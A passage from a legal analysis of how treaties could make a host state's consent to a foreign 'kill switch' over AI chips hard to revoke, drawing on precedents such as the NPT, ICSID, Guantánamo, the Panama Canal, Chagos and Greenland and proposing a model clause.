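The most tempting countermeasure is to press the switch, which the articles do not rule out in principle. The switch holder would be setting aside its duty to respect the host state's sovereignty, or its duty to issue licences, in response to a breach of the same treaty. The Commission thought that measures connected to the broken obligation were more likely to be proportionate.

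Pausing the chips could therefore qualify as a countermeasure if the switch holder can release them undamaged. Burning them out could not qualify, because countermeasures must be reversible as far as possible and irreparable damage looks like punishment. Article 50 also protects fundamental human rights, so the switch holder would have to leave hospitals running. It would probably have to limit the pause to chips capable of the training runs the treaty was meant to prevent.

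Article 50 also forbids countermeasures that involve force, which leaves little room to justify a shutdown as a countermeasure. The argument that a state may revoke treaty consent at any time is strongest for armed force. If a shutdown counts as force, revocation may well take effect even though it breaches the treaty, but the switch holder cannot then use the shutdown as a countermeasure. Hafner made this distinction for troops. If a shutdown is not force, the treaty consent probably remains valid until the treaty ends, in which case the switch holder can rely on that consent and needs no countermeasure.

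Pressing the switch as a countermeasure matters only if a tribunal decides that sovereignty lets a state revoke even its consent to a harmless pause, but still holds the state liable for breaking its promise. That is a minority position under current legal authority, but a switch holder should be ready for it. If a tribunal ruled that way, the holder could do temporarily, and after a warning, much of what the treaty had let it do by right.

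### A shutdown two weeks or thirteen months later

Suppose a host state has 50,000 chips under a treaty that either side can leave on twelve months' written notice. The treaty lets the switch holder pause the chips if anyone uses them for a training run above an agreed size. On 1 March 2030 the host state gives proper written notice that it is leaving the treaty, but adds that its consent to the switch ends at once. On 10 March it begins an oversized run. The switch holder either pauses all 50,000 chips on 15 March 2030 or waits until 1 April 2031 to pause them.

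| Legal view | Pause on 15 March 2030 | Pause on 1 April 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty consent lasts until the notice expires | Lawful, because the oversized run permits it | Unlawful, because consent ended on 1 March 2031 |
| Revocation takes effect at once but breaks the treaty | Unlawful unless it is a valid countermeasure | Unlawful, with a remote chance of a countermeasure over unpaid compensation |
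| The host state is free to revoke at any time | Unlawful, and the host state broke no promise by revoking | Unlawful |

Under the ordinary law of treaties, the notice is valid but does not take effect "at once". The host state's consent to the switch holder's control lasts until 1 March 2031, and the host state agreed to the kind of pause imposed on 15 March 2030. Without the oversized run, that pause would be unlawful, because revoking consent is not grounds for using the switch.

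If revocation took effect immediately but in breach, the switch holder has to defend the March 2030 pause as a countermeasure. It had two weeks to demand compliance, give notice and offer talks, and it could also plead urgency because the run was already under way. The run is a separate breach that supports its case. The switch holder should release the chips if the host state stops the run, restores its consent and repairs any damage. Even if the host state refuses, the justification largely disappears on 1 March 2031, because the treaty would have ended by then anyway, leaving no consent to restore. The switch holder could then claim only that the host state still owed it compensation, and idling 50,000 chips to collect a debt would be hard to defend as proportionate.

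Only the view taken in the Rhodes resolution would let the host state revoke its consent at any time, and that resolution concerns armed force. To rely on it, the host state would have to show that the pause amounted to force, perhaps because the chips also ran its hospitals, and that the resolution's reasoning extends beyond soldiers sent to help a government. If it succeeded, the switch holder would have used force unlawfully on either date. The host state would still be responsible for the oversized training run, because revoking its consent to the switch did not release it from the limit on training.

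The choice between these views could affect who bears a large loss. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, idling all of them costs $2.4 million a day, so a pause from 15 March 2030 to 1 March 2031 would cost about $840 million. The host state could try to recover that money if the pause was unlawful, but would otherwise have to absorb the loss.

Under all three views, the switch holder may not actively shut down working chips on 1 April 2031. Under a licence design, though, it might only have to decline to sign the next licence. Its treaty duty to sign would have ended on 1 March along with the host state's consent, so the chips could stop within days without the switch holder having clearly broken any rule.

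## Drafting clauses that make consent hard to revoke

In the example of the 50,000 chips, the switch holder lost its rights when the host state's notice took effect, because nothing in the treaty remained in force for the host state after it withdrew. Better drafting could protect those rights. From weakest to strongest, a treaty can delay the host state's withdrawal, forbid withdrawal, forbid revoking the consent itself, keep the consent in force after the treaty ends, or attach the consent to the chips for as long as they work. Governments have tried a version of each.

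### Long notice and stated reasons

The mildest clause lets the host state withdraw after giving notice and reasons. Under Article X(1) of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and identify the events.

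North Korea has used this clause twice. In early 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wanted samples from two waste sites because it suspected that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When North Korea refused, the agency invoked its power to demand a "special inspection", which it had never used before, according to the International Peace Institute (2010). North Korea gave notice of withdrawal that March, citing American military exercises with South Korea and bias at the agency. Britain, Russia and the United States publicly questioned whether these counted as extraordinary events under the treaty, but no one had the power to reject the notice. After talks with the United States, North Korea "suspended" its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

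Ford recounts in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that American officials later confronted North Korea with evidence of secret work on enriching uranium, and that North Korea completed its exit in January 2003. This time it gave one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the three-month notice period in 1993. That argument is weak because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but has no rule for pausing one and restarting it ten years later. The other parties also had no time to respond to North Korea's new reasons for leaving.

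Whether North Korea has legally left the NPT is still disputed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, while other writers treat North Korea as having left. The dispute has made little practical difference, since North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and kept its programme despite UN sanctions. Iran may be the next to leave. Its parliament was debating an exit in November 2026 (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026), and ten days later the head of its national security committee said parliament could quickly pass the necessary law once the country's leaders decided (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, *Fars*, 2026).

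A drafter can fix some of these weaknesses. The treaty can provide that a suspended notice lapses, so a state that later decides to revoke consent must restart the notice period. It can also let a tribunal check the stated reasons before the notice takes effect.

The length of the notice period is harder to agree on. Finke recommends four months for a treaty limiting AI, shorter than the notice in most of the 86 agreements covered by an earlier study. Finke reasons that a member may need to leave because a state outside the treaty has bought enough chips to catch up, and that developers have built a large data centre in as little as four months. But Finke assumes that no party can shut down another's chips. A switch holder would want a much longer notice period, because under this kind of clause its rights end when that period does.

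### A ban on leaving the treaty

A stronger clause might bar any party from withdrawing before a set date, such as 1 January 2040. Permanent bans are rare, but temporary ones are fairly common. The Paris Agreement on climate change did not let states give notice of withdrawal for its first three years, and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. It gave notice on 4 November 2019, the first day it could, and left a year later. When Trump withdrew the country again in 2025, the three years had passed, so only the year's notice applied.

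The temporary ban held for almost two and a half years against a government that wanted to leave the Paris Agreement. This is encouraging for a switch holder, but the agreement let each country set its own emissions target, so waiting did the United States very little harm. A government that thought a rival was about to shut down its computing would have a much stronger reason to break such a ban.

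A ban on withdrawal removes any argument that the treaty's silence or nature implies a right to leave. A party could still leave on other grounds in the Vienna Convention, such as material breach, or if all the parties agree. The host state could also try to revoke its consent to the switch while staying in the treaty, so the drafter should address that consent expressly.

### A ban on revoking the consent itself

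The best precedent comes from investment law. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, administers arbitration between states and foreign investors under a 1965 convention. Both sides must consent in writing, and once they have, "no party may withdraw its consent unilaterally" (Article 25(1)).

Jamaica tested this rule in 1974, when it imposed a large new levy on bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and told ICSID that it would no longer submit disputes about minerals. Three American-owned aluminium companies already had contracts in which Jamaica had agreed to ICSID arbitration. Jamaica refused to take part when they brought claims, but the tribunals went ahead and held in 1975 that the notice affected only consent Jamaica had not yet given.

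The rule worked because arbitrators can sit abroad and decide a case without the state's help. A switch that works by withholding licences can also be operated from abroad without the host state's help. If the host state can physically block the switch, the ban on revocation gives the switch holder only a claim for breach.

Irrevocable consent to a shutdown is also much riskier for a state than irrevocable consent to arbitration, which still gives it a hearing before it loses anything. A host state could lose its computing before anyone heard its objection, so it could reasonably insist on a very fast hearing in return for giving up its right to revoke.

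### Consent that survives the treaty

A state cannot escape Article 25(1) by leaving the ICSID Convention, because Article 72 preserves obligations that arise from consent given before the World Bank, the Convention's depositary, receives the state's notice of departure. Bolivia gave notice in 2007, Ecuador in 2009 and Venezuela in 2012, and each departure took effect six months later.

Ecuador's departure did not stop claims that investors had already filed. Occidental, an American oil company, had started a case against Ecuador in 2006. The tribunal issued its award in 2012, nearly three years after the departure, and Ecuador eventually paid about a billion dollars.

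The harder disputes were about investors who had not filed a claim when the state gave notice. Most investment treaties contain only the state's open offer to arbitrate, which an investor accepts by bringing a claim. Euro Telecom filed against Bolivia after the notice but before the departure took effect, and the ICSID case ended without a ruling on whether the offer was still open. In 2017, two tribunals disagreed about claims that investors had filed against Venezuela in the six months between its notice and its departure. In *Blue Bank*, the tribunal thought the offer had remained open, though it dismissed the case for another reason. In *Fábrica de Vidrios*, the tribunal held that Article 72 protected only consent that both sides had completed before the notice.

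A kill switch treaty could easily raise the same problem. Suppose a host state agrees in 2028 that a foreign inspectorate may control "all chips supplied under this Agreement", gives notice in 2030, and receives another 10,000 chips during the notice period. The state could argue that its consent was never complete for the new chips. The drafter should specify when consent becomes complete, and an obvious choice is when each chip is delivered.

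Other treaties keep whole sets of obligations in force for a fixed period after a state leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for another 20 years. Italy left at the start of 2016, and Rockhopper, a British oil company, brought a claim the following year over a refused drilling permit. Rockhopper won about €190 million in 2022. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, but Italy's departure had not prevented the claim.

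The states that wrote a survival clause can still cancel it together. In 2020, 23 members of the European Union agreed to end their investment treaties with one another, including the clauses meant to protect investors afterwards. A switch holder would rarely have to worry about cancellation, since nobody could cancel the clause without its agreement. Its bigger problem is choosing a period long enough that the host state can't wait it out but short enough that the host state is likely to sign.

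### Consent tied to the chips

Nuclear suppliers made the recipient's obligations last as long as the reactor or fuel supplied, rather than for a fixed number of years.

The IAEA's safeguards are inspections and measurements meant to show that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. They require each state's consent, which it gives in an agreement with the agency. Under the standard agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, safeguards cover all of a country's nuclear material but last only while the country remains a member. An older type of agreement covers particular items, usually ones that a foreign supplier has provided. In 1973 the agency's board decided (in GOV/1621) that these older agreements should last as long as the state actually uses the items. If an agreement ended sooner, its rights and duties should continue for the supplied nuclear material until the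 agency ended safeguards on it, according to the IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989). The agency normally ends them once the state has returned the material, used it up or diluted it beyond recovery.

Safeguards also cover what the items produce. If a supplied reactor makes plutonium, the plutonium comes under safeguards, as does any material later made with it.

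American law requires similar terms in nuclear cooperation agreements. Under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, as printed in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the other country must guarantee safeguards on American material and equipment for as long as these remain under its "jurisdiction or control", even if the agreement ends "for any reason". An agreement with a country that has no nuclear weapons must, in most cases, also let the United States demand the items back if that country tests a nuclear weapon or ends its IAEA safeguards. The president can waive some of these terms.

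Congress strengthened the section in 1978, and a dispute over an older agreement shows why the wording matters. The United States had supplied India's Tarapur power station under a 30-year agreement signed in 1963. When it expired in 1993, India maintained that its obligations had expired too, and the United States disagreed. Safeguards continued mainly because India chose to accept a new IAEA agreement for the plant in 1994.

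Even a well-drafted agreement may not stop a state from expelling foreign inspectors, as North Korea showed. The Soviet Union had supplied it with a small research reactor, and a 1977 agreement put that reactor under IAEA safeguards independently of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those safeguards should have survived North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty in 2003. But North Korea expelled the inspectors days before it announced its withdrawal, and the agency has had none in the country since 2009.

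### How well the nuclear terms would suit chips

A seller could supply chips on similar terms. The clause might read: "The host state's consent applies to each supplied chip for as long as the chip remains under its jurisdiction or control, whether or not this Agreement is in force." A host state that disliked this could refuse the chips or send them back, but it could not keep them and revoke the consent it gave to get them. This seems both fair and legally sound.

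Licensed chips would avoid the North Korean problem, because expelling inspectors would not keep them running. The switch holder would keep its legal right and have a practical way to use it.

The comparison is weaker in other ways, mostly because a foreign switch can shut equipment down, whereas a power station under safeguards inspection still produces electricity. A state that lets inspectors stay after a treaty ends gives up some privacy and control, but one that leaves a switch in place risks losing the equipment's whole output. A tribunal would probably require clearer words before holding that such a burden outlasts the treaty, since international courts tend to read ambiguous limits on sovereignty narrowly.

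A supplier's right to demand nuclear items back is a closer parallel to a kill switch, because it also deprives the state of their use. But that right arises only after a serious event, and under the 2007 agreement between the United States and India, a supplier that uses it must pay fair market value. A kill switch treaty could copy both limits by listing the events that allow a long shutdown and requiring compensation for any chip that never works again.

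AI models, unlike plutonium, can also be copied. A country could train a model on covered chips, copy it to other chips within hours and return the covered ones. Consent tied to the chips would not cover the copy. A treaty could require the host state to keep such models on monitored chips, but inspectors would find a file far harder to trace than a shipment of spent fuel.

AI chips also usually stay useful for only a few years, whereas a reactor can run for 40 or more. This short lifespan makes the clause easier for a host state to accept, but the switch holder's protection fades unless the host state keeps buying chips.

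A host state that can make advanced chips can also exit gradually by switching to its own chips, made without the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie take some comfort in how slow this would be, because other states would have time to react. They also suggest deliberately spreading the supply chain so that no country or bloc can make these chips alone, and note that no country has the whole chain for the most advanced chips today. That may not last. Ansari warns that chipmaking could become less concentrated in about the time it would take to develop and install the necessary hardware.

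A treaty can forbid the host state from making or installing chips that lack the mechanism. But that duty is not attached to any supplied chip, so it would end with the treaty unless the drafter gave it its own survival clause.

### What the draft superintelligence agreement provides

The most detailed published draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, and a technical body would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Monitoring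 may include "remote deactivation capabilities", which would let the council disable chips if it could not verify what they were doing.

The draft's withdrawal clause, Article XV, borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement has no end date, and a party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give 12 months' notice but, unlike under that treaty, does not have to say what the events were.

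Under the draft, a state that wants to leave must first move its chipmaking equipment and covered clusters of monitored chips to places the council controls, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. Nuclear suppliers attach lasting duties to equipment that the state keeps, whereas a state leaving under this draft would keep no large clusters.

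The clause has a gap, however. The state must cooperate during the 12 months, but its withdrawal takes effect even if the chips are still there. A government could stall for a year, leave the agreement and keep its chips. It would still be responsible for the breach, but it would no longer be a party. The drafters could close this gap by delaying withdrawal until the council certifies that the chips are gone.

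Scher and colleagues rely on Article XII of their draft, which authorises "Protective Actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence. These can include sabotage by cyber operations and military strikes, and Article XV still allows them against a state that has withdrawn. Scher and colleagues also mention kill switches. American and Chinese officials could each install one in the other country's clusters, or all new chips could require continuing approval from several countries. They left both options out of the withdrawal clause because they wanted to keep the draft's deterrents to a minimum.

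Putting military strikes in the same treaty as remote deactivation is legally risky, because a conflict between Article XII, which covers strikes, and a peremptory norm would also invalidate the article on deactivation. Scher and colleagues base Article XII on self-defence but extend it to pre-emptive action, and states have long disagreed about how far self-defence allows that.

### A model clause

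A drafter could combine the best features of these precedents in one article:

1. The Host State consents to the Switch Holder pausing any Listed Chip used in a training run above the Agreed Limit. A pause must leave the chip undamaged and end within 30 days, unless the Tribunal extends it.
2. The Switch Holder may not pause chips listed in Annex B, which serve hospitals, utilities, emergency services or national defence.
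3. This Article replaces all earlier permissions. Consent is complete for each Listed Chip on delivery, and the Host State may not revoke it afterwards.
4. This Article applies to each Listed Chip until the chip is eight years old, or until the Host State returns or destroys it, even if a party withdraws or the Agreement ends. Until then, the Switch Holder must license the chip except during a lawful pause. At eight years, it must unlock the chip permanently.
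5. The Tribunal must hear any complaint about a pause within three days. It may release chips, award compensation or suspend this consent. No party may suspend or end this consent for breach in any other way.
6. The parties expect AI to become far more capable and their economies to depend on it. These changes do not end this consent, but either party may ask the Tribunal to revise Annex B.

The table tests this article against the exits in the Vienna Convention.

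| Exit | Can drafting close it? | What the model clause does |
|---|---|---|
| Right to leave implied from silence | Yes | States how long consent lasts |
| Withdrawal by notice | Yes | Keeps consent alive after withdrawal |
| Termination for breach | Mostly | Sends complaints to a tribunal |
| Impossibility | Partly | Nothing, so the parties need a plan for lost keys |
| Error or fraud | Partly | Nothing, so the host state should test the chips before signing |
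| Fundamental change of circumstances | Disputed | Names the expected changes |
| Coercion by force | No | Nothing |
| Conflict with a peremptory norm | No | Limits shutdowns to harmless pauses |

The parties can replace the normal remedies for breach because Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty to set its own rules on breach. The host state gives up a lot by agreeing to this, because if the switch holder shut down the wrong chips, the host state could only go to the Tribunal, not cancel its consent. The three-day hearing makes this tolerable. If the switch holder boycotted the Tribunal or ignored its orders, a court would be unlikely to hold the host state to paragraph 5.

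Lawyers disagree about whether a treaty can exclude the doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances. The switch holder would argue that paragraph 6 settles the matter, since a state can invoke only a change that the parties did not foresee, and here they have written down what they expect. The host state would reply that saying they foresaw every change does not mean that they did. It could add that the International Law Commission treated the doctrine as an objective rule of law, not as a term that courts read into a treaty, which suggests that the parties cannot exclude it by agreement.

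Paragraph 6 is probably best read as excluding only the changes it names. Finke suggests that one likely ground for invoking fundamental change would be a state outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. Paragraph 6 does not mention this. A careful drafter would add it to the excluded changes and let the Tribunal relax the Agreed Limit if it happened, because a host state with no lawful way to respond would be tempted to cheat.

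No wording can protect consent that a state gave under an unlawful threat of force, because the same threat would have produced the wording. Article 45 of the Vienna Convention reflects this by listing the grounds for challenging a treaty that a state can lose if it carries on with the treaty after learning the facts. The list includes error, fraud, breach and fundamental change of circumstances, but not coercion or conflict with a peremptory norm. A new peremptory norm can also end an existing treaty that conflicts with it, so a clause that was valid on signature might not stay valid for all eight years.

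### Why a narrower switch is safer

The model clause allows only pauses that damage nothing and spare essential services. This makes the switch less powerful but the consent much harder to challenge. Some argue, as in the Rhodes resolution, that a state may revoke its consent whatever it has promised. That argument concerns armed force, and very few governments would call a harmless 30-day pause a use of force. The ordinary law of treaties should therefore apply, and under it paragraphs 3 and 4 are likely to hold.

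A narrow clause also gives both sides less to argue about. A tribunal can much more easily check whether a training run exceeded a stated limit than whether it was "dangerous". The host state knows what it has accepted, so it would struggle to claim later that it had misunderstood the switch or that the switch holder had interpreted a vague permission too broadly.

Under the exemptions, a government could hide a forbidden training run on chips listed as serving a hospital. Inspectors would have to watch exempt chips more closely, and the treaty should require separate buildings for them. Scher and Thiergart also recommend against housing AI chips with other important computing, because cutting power to the site would shut down both.

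A thirty-day pause may also be too short if the host government is determined to finish the run. The Tribunal can extend the pause, but the switch holder might want authority to destroy the chips as a last resort. It should negotiate that authority in a separate treaty, so that a successful challenge to it would leave the consent to pauses intact.

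## Tying consent to territory, third states or an international body

The model clause attaches consent to individual chips, so the switch holder's rights end as the chips wear out. Governments that wanted foreign rights to last longer have attached them to land, given them to a state outside the treaty, or entrusted them to an international organisation. Land is the traditional choice, and the best-known case is the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, which Cuba has wanted closed for more than 60 years.

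### A lease that only the tenant can end alone

The United States took control of Cuba after defeating Spain in 1898. According to the Congressional Research Service (2015), Cuba had to agree to lease land for naval stations before the United States would stop administering the island. In the 1903 lease, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the United States recognises Cuba's "ultimate sovereignty" over the land, and Cuba consents to American "complete jurisdiction and control" while the United States occupies it. The United States may use the land as a coaling or naval station "and for no other purpose".

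A 1934 treaty made the US lease of a base in Cuba harder to end. Under Article III of the treaty, printed in the US Statutes at Large, the lease continues until both states agree to modify or abrogate it, or the United States abandons the base. A book summarised in dwkcommentaries' *Does Cuba Have a Right To Terminate the U.S. Lease* therefore denies that the lease is perpetual. That is correct by definition, but Cuba cannot end the lease in either of these ways on its own.

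Cuba's revolutionary government cashed one rent cheque for Guantánamo Bay in 1959 and has refused every one since. The rent is about $4,085 a year. The government argues that the United States extracted the lease by force. In 1901 Congress made ending the occupation of Cuba conditional on Cuba accepting the Platt Amendment, which required it to provide land for naval stations and gave the United States a right to intervene. Cuba's account is fair, but the rule against treaties obtained by threats of force came later. Cuba also confirmed the lease in 1934, when the two states abolished the right of intervention.

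Cuba has a better argument for ending the lease, which is that the United States has breached it. The lease allows only coaling and naval stations, but the United States has run a prison camp for terrorism suspects at Guantánamo since 2002. The United States can reply that the navy still uses the base, so the lease's main purpose survives. No tribunal has heard the dispute.

In February 1964 Cuba cut off the water supply to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay. The navy brought water in by ship and built a desalination plant. The base has lasted at least partly because American forces occupy it and can do without Cuba's help. A switch holder that licenses chips from abroad can also do without the host state's help.

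A kill switch treaty could copy the 1934 wording and stay in force until both governments agreed to end it. The host state could not then withdraw by giving notice, but it could still rely on breach and the Vienna Convention's other grounds for ending a treaty. If the switch holder began using the switch for a new purpose, the host state could make the same argument that Cuba makes about the prison.

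### The Panama Canal's permanent neutrality

The United States and Panama signed two treaties in 1977. One transferred the canal to Panama at the end of 1999. The other declared the canal permanently neutral and open to all nations' ships in peace and war, and allowed only Panama to keep military forces in the country after the transfer.

The US Senate approved the neutrality treaty on a condition proposed by Senator Dennis DeConcini of Arizona. If anyone closed the canal or interfered with its operation, the United States and Panama could each independently take the steps they thought necessary to reopen it, including using military force in Panama. This would be very strong standing consent, because the United States would decide for itself when to act.

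After protests in Panama, the US Senate added that the condition gave no right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. Panama's instrument of ratification included an understanding that any such measures must respect the UN Charter, including its ban on the use of force. The two governments therefore ratified the same treaty without clearly agreeing whether American troops could enter over Panama's objection.

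The duty of neutrality looks very durable. The parties called it permanent, so Panama could hardly argue that they meant to allow withdrawal. About 40 other states have also joined a protocol promising to respect it. The American claim to use force is much weaker. Panama may never have accepted it on American terms, and many lawyers think a state can revoke its consent to force at any time.

The United States invaded Panama in December 1989 and said that one of its reasons was to protect the canal treaties. The UN General Assembly deplored the invasion by 75 votes to 20, with 40 abstentions. The invasion did not settle what the DeConcini condition means, because nobody had closed the canal beforehand and the main aim was to remove Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega.

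The host state could permanently promise not to run forbidden training on its chips and, in a separate, narrower grant, give another state the power to pause them. If that other state's parliament attached conditions to the power, the host state should have to accept them expressly before the treaty entered into force.

### Diego Garcia and Greenland

Recent negotiators have offered the host state clearer recognition of its sovereignty in return for lasting foreign rights. Diego Garcia, the largest of the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean, has a joint British and American base. Britain separated the islands from Mauritius in 1965, before Mauritian independence, and later evicted up to 2,000 people. In a 2019 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that the separation was not based on the free and genuine will of the people concerned.

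Under an agreement signed in May 2025, Mauritius would gain sovereignty over the Chagos Islands and Britain would lease back Diego Garcia for at least 99 years. Britain would pay at least £120 million a year, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain* (2026). Mauritius could end the agreement early only if Britain failed to pay, if Britain attacked or threatened to attack it, or if an attack on it was launched from the base. A kill switch treaty could set similarly few grounds for ending it.

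The agreement is not in force. President Trump, who had at first supported it, turned against it in January 2026, and the British legislation ran out of time in May. In September the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said Britain could not go ahead without American support. Anadolu's *British premier seeks to ‘recast’ UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, now wants to "recast" the arrangement and has suggested the Greenland agreement as a possible model. The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026) reports that Burnham and his Mauritian counterpart, Navin Ramgoolam, agreed in November to draw up a shared plan by the end of the year.

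Mauritius insists that any talks about the base proceed "on the basis of our sovereignty", as quoted in Le Mauricien's *Souveraineté et décolonisation*. But it has little control over the timing. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) argues that by offering the lease, Mauritius tied its sovereignty to the changing priorities of great powers. The United States is not a party to the agreement but has in practice been able to block it. A 99-year commitment gives no protection until the treaty enters into force, and its length may give others more reasons to delay ratification.

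Greenland is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark. After Trump had threatened for months to seize it, the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement on 22 September 2026 that expands American military rights there. It amends a 1951 agreement that, according to Nunatsiaq News' *The defence of Greenland Part 4*, was to last "for the duration of the North Atlantic Treaty". The new text, in the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, describes the arrangements as permanent and reaffirms Danish sovereignty.

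The United States may expand its base at Pituffik, set up new defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, and establish others with details decided by mutual agreement. If the parties' committee cannot agree on the details within 90 days, the matter goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. The framework is meant to be permanent, but Denmark and Greenland still have some say over each addition. A kill switch treaty could likewise fix consent for existing data centres and require further agreement for new ones.

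Before the signing, Trump claimed that the deal would give the United States permanent control over Greenland's security, while Denmark and Greenland denied that it would compromise Greenland's sovereignty, according to Reuters' *Greenland, Denmark say Trump deal won't compromise sovereignty* (2026). These claims do not necessarily conflict, because a state can remain sovereign over land while owing another state a lasting right to use it, as Germany did over the Kiel Canal in the *Wimbledon* case.

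The agreement has no end date and "may only be amended by mutual consent", as quoted in *Terms of the Greenland Deal* (Hinderaker, 2026). That wording does not mention withdrawal, whereas the 1934 Cuban treaty covers both modification and abrogation. Denmark could try to argue that leaving a treaty is not amending it, but this would probably fail, because the general law presumes that a party cannot leave a treaty that does not mention withdrawal, and the parties called these arrangements permanent. Even so, a drafter copying the Greenland text should write "amended or terminated".

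The agreement was to take effect only after Denmark, together with Greenland, completed the necessary parliamentary steps, according to ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026). If Greenland becomes independent, it is to remain in NATO and take on Denmark's rights and obligations under the agreement.

### Why tribunals resist permanent burdens on land

A right of way that binds every later owner of the land is a servitude. States have sometimes claimed similar rights over foreign territory. If international law recognised such servitudes, a state's consent to a kill switch for a data centre could bind whoever later governed the land under it.

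An 1818 treaty gave Americans the liberty to fish off parts of Newfoundland "for ever". In the *North Atlantic Coast Fisheries* arbitration of 1910, the United States argued that this liberty was a servitude attached to the territory, so Britain could not regulate the fishing without American agreement. The tribunal found no evidence that the negotiators of 1818 knew of this doctrine. It traced the idea to the Holy Roman Empire, where rulers had held overlapping powers, and thought it poorly suited to modern sovereign states. To accept the claim, the tribunal would have required express evidence that Britain had given up part of its sovereignty.

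But Britain did not win the right to end the fishing. Its regulations had to be reasonable, made in good faith and consistent with the treaty. A host state in the same position could set safety rules for the equipment that operates a switch, but could not use them to make the switch useless.

Ten years later, three jurists advised the League of Nations on the Åland Islands in the Baltic. Russia had promised Britain and France in 1856 not to fortify them. Finland, newly independent from Russia, now held the islands, and Sweden wanted them to stay unfortified although it was not a party to the promise. The jurists doubted that international servitudes existed in the technical sense. But they concluded that the 1856 settlement served the interests of Europe as a whole, so any state holding the islands had to respect it and any interested state, including Sweden, could insist on compliance.

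Lawyers now call this kind of arrangement a territorial regime. Under a 1978 convention on state succession, such regimes survive when a new state takes over the territory, and the International Court of Justice applied this rule to Slovakia in the Danube dams case. But the convention excludes foreign military bases, so the rule would not bind an independent Greenland to keep the American bases. This helps explain why the 2026 agreement requires Greenland to accept them expressly.

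A permanent burden on territory seems harder to justify for chips than for a river or an island, because an owner can move a chip abroad and will probably replace it within a few years. That seems true even if, as supporters of a kill switch might argue, preventing dangerous AI is at least as important to other states as keeping the Åland Islands unfortified. One tribunal hesitated to find such a burden in fishing rights granted "for ever", so another would need very clear words to find one on land beneath a data centre.

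Even if the switch were treated as a territorial regime, the host state's consent would not become irrevocable. The rule on territorial regimes covers what happens when one state replaces another, so it would make it harder for a new state to withdraw, but it does not remove the original host state's grounds for doing so. The Vienna Convention exempts treaties establishing boundaries from the doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances, but it has no similar exemption for bases or canals.

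### Whose consent counts, and how fair the bargain was

Self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political status, limits what a government can give away. The International Law Commission included it in its 2022 list of peremptory norms. Before the Greenland agreement, officials had discussed giving the United States sovereignty over its bases there, as Britain has over its bases in Cyprus. Gehring and Hadjigeorgiou argued in *Why US Sovereign Bases in Greenland Would Violate International Law* (2026) that Denmark could not validly agree to this. Chatham House's *If Trump's 'framework' Greenland agreement relies on creating 'sovereign' bases* (2026) argued that no state can now transfer significant territory if the local population objects.

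The final agreement avoids most of this objection because it leaves sovereignty unchanged and Greenland's government signed it. Its independence clause is harder to defend. Cuba accepted American naval stations to end an occupation, and Cyprus accepted British bases when it became independent. Greenlanders could argue that they too would have to accept foreign bases to gain statehood. Denmark would answer that Greenland's elected government agreed to the clause beforehand, which neither the Chagos islanders nor a colonial people under direct rule could do.

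A kill switch does not transfer territory, so a people whose own elected government accepted one would have a weak claim that it violated their right to self-determination. The claim would be much stronger if the Danish government consented to a switch over Greenland's data centres without asking Greenland. A drafter should get the approval of any territory with a recognised right to self-determination.

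Critics of long leases also call them unequal treaties, imposed by a stronger state that gave little in return. The Soviet Union, China and many newly independent states used this argument in the twentieth century. Under the Vienna Convention, inequality alone does not make a treaty void, but a host state that seems to have been cheated will get more sympathy when it tries to leave. Rent, mutual switches and a fair tribunal would weaken this argument.

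### Giving a right to a state outside the treaty

A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not joined it, but it can give that state rights. Under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention, a right arises if the parties intend it and the outside state assents, which is presumed unless there is some sign to the contrary. Under Article 37(2), the parties cannot revoke or modify that right without the outside state's consent if they intended that consent to be required.

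The International Law Commission's 1964 draft required a third state's consent to revoke its right under a treaty, unless the treaty showed that the parties meant the right to be revocable. Some governments complained that this would give third states a veto. The Commission then reversed the default, partly so that states would not be afraid to grant rights of passage through canals and rivers. A drafter who wants the right to be irrevocable therefore has to say so. The third state should also accept the right in writing, because the Commission agreed unanimously that the parties could revoke it until the third state had shown its assent.

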